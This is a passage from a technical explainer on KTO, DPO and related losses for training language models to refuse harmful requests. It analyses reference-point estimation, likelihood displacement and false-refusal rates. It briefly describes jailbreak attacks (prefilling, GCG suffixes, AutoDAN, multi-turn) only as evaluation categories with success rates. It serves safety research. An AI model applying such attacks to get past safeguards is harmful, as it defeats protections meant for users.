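| 32 | 3.5 | 1.4 | almost 0% | 3% |

The floor removes negative errors in the estimate of z0 and keeps positive ones, so noise biases the estimate upward. Building a total batch of 32 from two records at a time doesn't help, because each of the 16 separate estimates of z0 still uses only two pairs.

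The last two columns matter because z0 also depends on which records share a step. If a step contains four stock refusals, each with a log-ratio of +20 after any of the four prompts, z0 is 20 and every refusal gets the maximum push of 0.25. If one of those refusals instead shares a step with three harmful answers at −20, the average log-ratio is −10, so z0 is set to zero and the refusal gets a push of only 0.105, even though it is equally good in both cases.

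KTO training code has to handle steps in which all the records have the same label. The code that Liu and colleagues published skips the half of the loss for the missing label. This keeps the run from failing but doesn't improve the estimate of z0, which still comes from whatever records are present.

The order of the training file can make one-sided steps common. Hugging Face's KTO software must read records in a fixed order because it prepares the mismatched pairs in advance from neighbouring records. If a file lists all the refusals first, many steps will contain only refusals, so shuffling the file before training makes sense. With a fixed order, a second pass through the data also repeats the same mismatched pairs, so their errors don't average out.

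Some users have run KTO successfully on datasets with only one kind of label. If all the responses are labeled bad, Hugging Face advises a cautious learning rate. Training on such a dataset only lowers the probability of the responses in it, and nothing in the data determines which responses should become more likely instead.

### Learning rates that are too high

According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, if the rewards of good and bad responses both fall, it is a sign that the learning rate is too high. Ideally, only the rewards of bad responses fall. A flat reward for good responses is not a warning sign if the reference model has already been through SFT, because there may be little left to improve.

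KTO may recover poorly from oversized training steps, because its gradient shrinks when a good response falls far below the reference point. A few such steps could therefore make a good refusal so unlikely that later steps hardly raise its probability.

This problem is easy to miss in the reward margin, the gap between the average rewards of good and bad responses. The margin rises even when both rewards fall, if the bad ones fall faster, although Hugging Face describes a rising margin as a sign of improvement. The software logs the two rewards separately, so a developer can check that good responses are not losing probability.

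Capping the size of the gradient limits the damage from any one bad batch. Hugging Face's software caps it at 1 by default, while Ethayarajh and colleagues used 10 in their search for good settings. This difference is another reason to test a learning rate before copying it from one setup to the other.

### The Singlish training curves

The Singlish study gives the clearest account of unstable KTO training on refusals. When Lim and colleagues ran KTO without SFT, rewards oscillated, and the KL divergence suddenly rose as rewards fell on what they call "unsafe examples". When they ran SFT first, the KL divergence stayed smooth.

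The hypothesis offered to explain these observations is that the spike makes the model prioritize good examples too much, so it learns too little from bad ones. The table of pushes above shows that a high z0 can have this effect. But "unsafe examples" could mean either refusals of harmful prompts or harmful answers to them. Falling rewards would be a problem only if the phrase means refusals, because training aims to lower the rewards of harmful answers.

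The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the spike happened. A high learning rate is an unlikely cause, because the study used a low rate for KTO. It also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and Hugging Face notes that LoRA typically uses a higher rate than full training. The batches weren't especially small either, at eight records per step, unless the team split those eight among several processors.

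A simpler explanation is that the model was learning to refuse. Many of the mismatched pairs in the Singlish data put a refusal after a harmful prompt, so the estimate would have risen as refusals became more likely, even if nothing had gone wrong.

This would also explain why SFT removed the spike. A probability can't exceed one, so a response's log-ratio can't exceed the negative of its log-probability under the reference model:

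$$r_\theta(x,y) \;\le\; -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

A refusal's log-ratio can rise to 60 if the untuned model gives the refusal a log-probability of −60, but only to 15 if SFT has already raised that log-probability to −15. Refusals can therefore raise z0 much less after SFT.

The balance of labels may have increased the priority on good examples. Each harmful prompt came with one good and one bad response, and each harmless prompt with one good response. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, good labels outnumbered bad ones by two to one. Lim and colleagues left both weights at 1, so the weighted ratio was also 2, above the maximum of 1.5 that the KTO paper recommends. The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the smooth run after SFT used the same weights.

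It is also unclear how much the instability harmed the final model. KTO without SFT, the unstable run, refused 76.5% of harmful prompts, while KTO after SFT refused 99.6%. But SFT alone reached 98.5%, so most of that difference came from SFT rather than from smoother KTO training. The unstable run also ended with a lower toxicity rate, 5.5% against 8.7%.

Smooth training curves don't guarantee a good model either. In the control that used only harmful prompts, Lim and colleagues found that the rewards and loss settled much faster than in the ordinary run, but the resulting model had a false refusal rate of 30.6%. When every prompt is harmful, refusing always lowers the loss, which makes training easier but the model worse.

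### A fix that changes the sign of z0

Lim and colleagues suspected that z0 was making the loss level off for the wrong examples. Their example was two desirable responses that both have a log-ratio of 10, one with a z0 of 5 and the other with a z0 of 10. They argued that the first is better because the model has moved less from the reference model, but KTO gives the second a much larger gradient.

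Their method, KTO-S, adds z0 when the log-ratio is positive and subtracts it when the log-ratio is negative. With S as the sign of the log-ratio, the value becomes

$$v_{\text{KTO-S}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta + S z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(-S z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

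They set β to 1 in the example for simplicity, but trained with β at 0.1. The strength of the push is very different in the two cases:

| Loss | β | Push when z0 is 5 | Push when z0 is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| KTO-S | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| KTO | 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.250 |
| KTO-S | 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.105 |

At β = 1, KTO pushes the second response 38 times as hard as the first. At β = 0.1, the setting the study used, it pushes the second only 6% harder, so the problem in the example hardly exists. KTO-S pushes the first response harder than the second, but it pushes both less than KTO does.

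In KTO, the gradient reflects how much a response still needs to improve. The argument's deeper flaw is treating a large gradient as a reward for a good response. A response with a log-ratio of 10 when z0 is 10 has gained no more than the policy's typical output, so KTO is supposed to push it harder than one whose log-ratio is already 5 nats above z0.

KTO-S differs from KTO only for responses with positive log-ratios, where a higher z0 now always weakens the push. In the first example in this section, with z0 overestimated at 25, KTO-S would cut the push on the refusal from 0.235 to 0.011, the same as the push on the letter. This restores the balance between them by training less on the refusal, without making the model learn more from the letter.

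The sign also makes the value jump where the log-ratio crosses zero. With z0 at 10 and β at 0.1, a desirable response's loss is 0.731 just below zero and 0.269 just above it, although the policy has barely changed. The jump is less harmful than it looks because training follows the push, which is 0.197 on both sides. But the loss curve becomes harder to interpret. A refusal with a log-ratio of +5 has a loss of 0.622 under KTO and 0.182 under KTO-S, so the same model can appear to have learned more under KTO-S.

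That weakens one of the study's findings, that the loss converged faster with KTO-S. The study also found smaller fluctuations in KL divergence, which is what the weaker pushes should produce. The final models were as follows:

| Training | Refusal rate | Toxicity rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 76.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| KTO-S | 75.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| SFT, then KTO | 99.6% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
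| SFT, then KTO-S | 99.5% | 8.5% | 4.1% |

In the runs without SFT, the steadier method, KTO-S, had a slightly lower refusal rate than KTO, which suggests that instability was not the reason the model failed to learn to refuse. Lim and colleagues write that KTO-S maintains KTO's safety performance. That is fair for the refusal and toxicity rates, but after SFT, false refusals rose from 1.0% with KTO to 4.1% with KTO-S.

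On 12,500 harmless test prompts, that is a rise from about 125 false refusals to more than 500, which is far too large to come from the choice of prompts. KTO-S could have caused it by weakening the pushes on good answers to harmless requests. If z0 were 20, an answer with a log-ratio of +10 would get less than a quarter of the push that KTO gives it. However, z0 should be small after SFT, which would make the two methods nearly the same. The rise could also come from variation between training runs, as in the Arabic study. One reported result for each method gives little reason to prefer KTO-S.

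### Fixing or smoothing the reference point

The most direct way to avoid errors in estimating z0 is to fix it at zero, but Ethayarajh and colleagues advise this only after SFT on the same good responses. By that advice, only a Singlish run that was already smooth could have used this remedy, not the one that had the spike.

Fixing z0 may do less harm than their own test suggests, because the test didn't meet their condition for leaving out the estimate. The model had been through SFT on UltraChat, a different dataset from the UltraFeedback data used for KTO training.

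Hugging Face offers an unpaired version of APO-Zero, which also needs no estimate. It recommends this version when the good responses are better than the model's default output. Refusals written by GPT-4o meet that condition for a model that usually complies with harmful requests, but the harmless half of the Singlish data doesn't, because Lim and colleagues used the original model's own answers there.

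A moving average keeps the estimate but makes it less noisy. Jung and colleagues use one for the shift in BCO, and one could also work for z0. If each new estimate had a weight of 10% and the old average 90%, the standard error with four records per step would fall from 10 nats to about 2.3. Applying the floor after averaging instead of before would also remove most of the upward bias. However, the average would lag behind sudden changes in the correct value, reflecting only about 65% of a change after ten steps.

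A steadier baseline may not be enough when good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompts. In a 2024 test, Jung and colleagues took most good labels from conversational prompts and most bad labels from standard language tasks. When only a quarter of the records came from prompts with both labels, KTO made the model worse than SFT alone on the standard tasks. BCO without its reweighting of prompts also did worse than SFT, despite its moving-average baseline. BCO with the reweighting did better than SFT, which suggests that the mix of labels was the problem.

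KTO's results also depended on the model. In a simulation of user feedback, Jung and colleagues found that KTO failed to align the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM on two of three datasets. They suggest that KTO may need a stronger model when good and bad labels come from different kinds of prompt. Undertraining could also have contributed, since the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was a fifth of what the KTO paper recommends.

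Liu and colleagues avoided this imbalance in their work on online training. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and a reward model chose the best and the worst. KTO then used the best as a good example and the worst as a bad one. This worked better than labelling responses good or bad by a score threshold. The result is a reason to collect both good and bad examples for each kind of prompt in refusal data, even though KTO doesn't require pairs.

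### What the software and the KTO researchers advise

Hugging Face has changed its advice on batch size, consistent with the arithmetic above. An older version of its guide recommended a total batch of 8 to 32 and suggested smaller batches for small datasets. The current version recommends 16 to 128 and suggests more passes through the data instead of smaller batches. Its defaults are eight records per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

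Another option is to update the reference model often so that it stays close to the policy, which keeps log-ratios and errors in z0 small. However, Liu and colleagues found with their "humanline" version of KTO that more frequent updates generally improve performance but make training less stable. The KTO formula suggests this happens because small log-ratios keep every response near the reference point, where the gradient is weighted most heavily, so training doesn't slow down as the model learns.

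The best interval between updates varied by task. In instruction following, Llama-3 8B did well with updates at every step and about as well with updates every four steps. In mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO, updating at every step made the rewards collapse. Intervals of 12 to 24 steps avoided the collapse but slowed learning. A developer working with a small model should probably start with the longer intervals.

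Liu and colleagues copy the policy into the reference model just before each policy update, so the next log-ratios measure the effect of that update. Copying it after the update gave worse results. If this were done at every step, the two models would be identical whenever KTO computed its loss, and every log-ratio would be zero.

They also limit each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, and in KTO they apply the limit to the mismatched pairs as well. Suppose one odd token in a mismatched response has a log-ratio of 12. With four records per step, it would raise z0 by 3 nats without the limit and by less than 0.4 with it. Many small differences can still add up over a long response, so the limit doesn't protect z0 from a general drift.

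These changes require a new learning rate or a new cap on the gradient. Smaller log-ratios need larger steps, but the moving reference model needs smaller ones, so the right setting could be anywhere from a tenth of the old value to four times that value. Hugging Face's software has a milder option, off by default, that replaces the reference model every 512 steps with a blend of 60% policy and 40% old reference model. No one has published results on refusals for either version, so anyone who uses them for refusal training should test for false refusals during the run as well as at the end.

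## Why can training on pairs weaken the refusals it is meant to strengthen?

DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. If the preferred response is a refusal, some of the probability it loses may go to harmful answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

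Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as differently worded refusals, but catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### How both responses lose probability

All responses depend on the same parameters, so a training step that changes one response also changes others. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

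$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

A small training step on a pair changes the preferred response's log-probability minus the rejected one's in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. This change is never negative, but the preferred response still becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This can happen when the two responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient.

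Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4, g_w·g_l is 5 and ‖g_l‖² is 9. The log-probability of the preferred response then falls by 1 unit and that of the rejected response falls by 4, so the gap grows by 3 and the DPO loss decreases.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this effect gradient entanglement. In its experiments, preferred and rejected responses both lost probability under DPO, while preferred responses gained probability under a related method, SPPO. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes an extreme case in training a model to call software tools. In one pair, the correct and wrong calls differed only by an extra `"n": 4`. Training with DPO on such pairs made both the correct and the wrong calls less likely.

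Preferred responses that lose probability early in training don't necessarily regain it with more training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probabilities of 92,900 preferred summaries during DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.99% lost more in the second. With SquaredPO, the loss function the paper proposes, the figure was only 10.91%.

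### Where the probability goes

To find out which responses gain, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred word, they trained the model with DPO to prefer that word to another. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

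| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the displacement was very large but harmless, because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". In the first three rows, the two words had similar meanings, and words with a different or opposite meaning gained probability.

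Training on pairs can weaken refusals because of how the model's last layer scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and it also has a vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of the two vectors, and a higher score means a higher probability. When DPO trains the model on a pair that ranks "No" above "Never", it moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

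Imagine that the vectors have only two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let "Yes" be (2, 0), "No" be (−2, 0) and "Never" be (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

| Token | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Yes | +2 |
| No | −2 |
| Never | −4 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards agreement. The example ignores changes to the token vectors, and Razin and colleagues' theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely. Real models are more complicated, but the theory predicts their behaviour fairly well.

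### Pairs with two refusals

If both responses to a harmful request are refusals, the preference pair can resemble "No" against "Never". Razin and colleagues produced many such pairs with a common procedure. They took harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had the model write two responses to each. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals ranked above non-refusals. If both responses were the same kind, a general reward model ranked them.

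The two models tested already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. If the 74.4% refusal rate also applies to the responses in Llama's pairs, fewer than 9% of those pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Over 90% of the pairs would then give the model no information about whether to refuse.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
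|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one case from the experiment in which Gemma was asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. It refused before DPO and complied afterwards.

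Training only on the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rates about as much as training on everything. Training only on pairs with two compliant answers lowered them about as much too, so the pairs with two refusals were not the only cause. In both groups, the responses within each pair are alike.

### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues measure this likeness with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one, then

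$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition under which the preferred response's probability falls, but it uses hidden vectors instead of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

The researchers tested the score on general preference data by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, did not predict these changes. Two refusals can share few words and still have very similar representations inside the model.

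The score also depends on length. If H_l points in the same direction as H_w but is 1.5 times as long, the score is half of ‖H_w‖². A short refusal paired with a long threatening letter could therefore score high because the letter is long. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer then tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers.

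Keeping only the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates above their starting points. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rates fall again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the preferred response, to the DPO loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO caused no displacement on a different set of pairs, which had responses from many models and labels from people.

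A developer who already has refusal labels may not need the score. Dropping every pair in which both responses refuse or both comply would probably bring much of the same benefit, although Razin and colleagues didn't test this. If those pairs cause much of the problem, that would also explain why DPO usually reduced harmful answers in the direct comparisons with KTO. The Wrocław study and Qin and colleagues' multilingual study, for example, trained on pairs of one safe and one harmful response.

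### Displacement in models that become safer

Displacement can also occur while a model becomes safer. In *Suan* (2026), the probability of preferred responses fell sharply when Gemma-2 was trained for safety, both with DPO and with a variant called SafeDPO. Yet preference training markedly improved resistance to attacks across the models in the study, so the lost probability must often have gone to other safe responses. With β at only 0.01, however, DPO damaged both the safety and the quality of the responses.

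Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, where they measured the probability of refusals that follow the opening words of a harmful answer. DPO made the tokens of these refusals less likely than in the original model, but it also made the model much harder to attack.

Falling refusal probabilities are therefore a warning sign, and only a test of what the model writes can show whether the fall is harmful.

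### Separate losses for refusing and for forgetting

Zhao and colleagues trace DPO's weakness on refusals to two features of its gradient. First, the push toward the refusal fades as the gap in log-probability between the refusal and the harmful answer widens, even if only the harmful answer has become less likely. Suppose a 200-token threatening letter loses 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats overall, and the refusal's probability hasn't changed. With β at 0.5, their setting, the push toward the refusal falls to about 1% of its initial strength, so DPO has mostly taught the model to avoid that particular letter.

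Second, nothing in the loss stops responses outside the pair from becoming more likely. If the update happens to raise the probability of some of them, the refusal's probability can fall as a result.

Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), replaces the comparison with two separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_h^{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

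Here y_s is the refusal, y_h is the harmful answer, and y_h^{<k} is a short opening of that answer. The first term is SFT with this opening added after the request, so the model learns to refuse from there. For the threatening letter, the opening might be "Dear neighbour, if you ever", and the model has to break off and refuse. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model.

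The push toward the refusal now has a constant strength of 1. The push against the harmful answer also starts at 1, but it falls to about 0.013 once that answer has lost 10 nats of log-probability. The model can therefore keep learning to refuse after it has nearly stopped unlearning the harmful answer.

A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the reference model with a safer model, for instance one trained with DPO. At the setting the developers used, a token that is 32 times as likely under the safer model as under the reference model gets a weight of 32^(1/5), or 2. They also added SFT on ordinary harmless requests to preserve general abilities.

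The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B cover three kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the harmful answer. GCG adds a misleading suffix to the request, and AutoDAN rewrites the prompt in natural language.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
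| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

Even SFT resisted prefilling attacks much better than DPO did. Against the other attacks, DPO and SFT did about equally well, and DOOR did modestly better than both. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded nearly half the time after every kind of training.

DPO might have done better with other settings. Zhao and colleagues trained every model for ten passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times the usual rate for DPO. Such large steps could have caused some of the displacement they found.

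The results on over-refusal are hard to interpret. XSTest refusal rates were 40.9% before training, 45.6% after DPO, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR, with lower rates treated as better. But in Yu and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B refused only 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts before DPO. The rates above 40% probably cover all 450 prompts, 200 of which are harmful. In that case, a perfect model would refuse 44.4%, and a rate higher than the original 40.9% could be an improvement.

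### Anchoring the preferred response

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, also protect the preferred response with an SFT-like term. Their loss has three parts:

- an anchor, which always rewards the preferred response for becoming more likely;
- a stabiliser, which penalises very low probabilities for the tokens of the rejected response;
- a margin term, which widens the gap between the two responses and switches off once the gap reaches a set size.

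SLIME's anchor matters most. On Gemma3-4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while DPO scored 5.15. Removing the anchor lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, which eliminated nearly all of its lead. SLIME also beat DPO on MT-Bench with Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. On Arena-Hard the differences were small, and DPO beat SLIME with Llama3.2-3B, 11.1 to 9.7.

Afanasyev and Iov did not test refusals, and the stabiliser looks unsuitable for them. For each token of the rejected response, the penalty before weighting is

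$$\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-\log \pi_\theta(t) - 1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

where π_θ(t) is the token's probability. The penalty is about 0.04 for a token with a probability of 90%, and about 21 for one with a probability of 1%. This makes sense when the rejected response is a decent answer that happens to be worse than another, because it keeps the model from forgetting ordinary language. When the rejected response is a threatening letter, the same term keeps the model from forgetting how to write it. A developer could remove the stabiliser for harmful prompts and keep the anchor. On Gemma3-4B, removing it lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.74, which was still above DPO's.

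### DPO without SFT first

SFT makes good responses likely before DPO begins, so skipping it makes DPO's task harder. In the KTO experiments, DPO without SFT produced long responses and invented conversations. KTO without SFT kept responses roughly the same length, and for the Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters it did about as well as SFT followed by KTO.

Displacement is a plausible explanation. A model that has just finished its first phase of training has seen many conversations and will readily continue one. If DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, such continuations could become more likely. But Ethayarajh and colleagues measured response length here, not the probability of the preferred responses, so the explanation is untested.

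SFT doesn't always prevent the problem either. In one of their sample outputs, a 30-billion-parameter Llama model trained with both SFT and DPO answered a question about television shows, then wrote several more turns for both the user and itself.

For safety, the best evidence is the gap of 8 to 10 points in harmful responses between DPO with and without an SFT stage in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, although the starting model there could already follow instructions. The table breaks the gap down by training data:

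| Share of safety examples in the training data | Increase in harmful responses without the SFT stage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6 points |
| 15% | 10.1 points |
| 100% | 8.2 points |

The increase was almost as large with no safety examples as with 15%, so the benefit of SFT can't have come mainly from practice at refusing. It may have come from better responses in general, or from more training.

DPO added little safety after SFT. With 15% safety data, people judged 25.6% of responses harmful after SFT alone and 30.5% after SFT and DPO. GPT-4 judged fewer responses harmful, but its rate was also higher after DPO (14.4%, compared with 11.2% after SFT alone). These figures come from a small sample, and on the full set of human-written prompts the two models were about equal. DPO did improve general quality. Responses after SFT and DPO beat the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4%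 after SFT alone.

### Does KTO avoid the problem?

KTO can also cause displacement, even though it doesn't compare two responses, because it still pushes bad responses down through the same shared parameters. If a batch contains both responses to a prompt and KTO weights them equally, its first step has the same direction as DPO's. Every log-ratio is zero at that point, so KTO pushes the refusal up exactly as hard as it pushes the harmful answer down. In the earlier example with gradients of 4, 5 and 9, the refusal would become less likely under both methods.

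DPO keeps the two pushes equal, so in this example the refusal continues to lose 1 nat of log-probability for every 3 nats by which the gap widens. Under KTO, the harmful answer falls faster than the refusal, and the push against the harmful answer weakens sooner than the push for the refusal. If β is 0.1 and z0 stays at zero, the refusal falls to about 1.8 nats below where it started, then recovers. This calculation assumes small steps and gradients that don't change during training, so it shows only that KTO can correct a mild displacement. If large steps or other examples drive the refusal very far down, KTO's push to raise it may become too weak to bring it back.

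KTO's data format may protect refusals more than its loss does. Most pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment contained two refusals, so one had to rank below the other. KTO would make both more likely if each response were judged on its own, but not if the labels came from splitting the pairs, which would mark the lower-ranked refusal as bad.

No published study seems to have tracked the probability of refusals during KTO training. Razin and colleagues leave KTO to future work. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* chose KTO partly because DPO fails on near-identical pairs, but plots the falling probabilities only for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate lowers the rewards of good and bad responses alike, which implies that displacement does happen under KTO, at least with poor settings.

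The nearest evidence comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They trained Pythia-6.9B on general preference data and used growing response length as a sign that a model was drifting away from its examples. Contrary to their expectations, the average response grew from 113.6 to 235.6 under KTO, and the win rate against the preferred responses dropped by 6.64%. They attribute this to the probability of good responses falling so far that KTO's curve flattens and stops correcting them. KTO still had clearly higher win rates than DPO, and more reasonable lengths, across a range of values for β.

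Length is an indirect measure, since a longer response isn't necessarily a displaced one, but a second test in the same study supports the same conclusion. KTO's win rate was 22.56% when Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses, compared with 48.33% when they discarded 99% of the bad ones. With so few good responses, the model also produced many repeated and meaningless tokens, and raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't solve the problem. KTO had almost no responses to make more likely, so it mostly made responses less likely, and the probability shifted to nonsense.

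The paper's own method, PRO, adds a term that treats all responses outside the training data as one group and limits how much probability that group can gain. PRO kept response length and win rate steady on the full data. With only 1% of the good responses, its win rate was at first 5.57%, but strengthening the term raised it to 57.21%.

PRO may help less with refusals. Any particular refusal in a training file has a tiny probability, so the group of unseen responses includes nearly everything the model might write, including harmful answers and other refusals. PRO limits the group's total probability but doesn't control how probability moves within it. Training would still need good examples of refusals to move probability toward refusing, so a KTO file made up almost entirely of harmful answers marked undesirable is a risky way to teach refusal.
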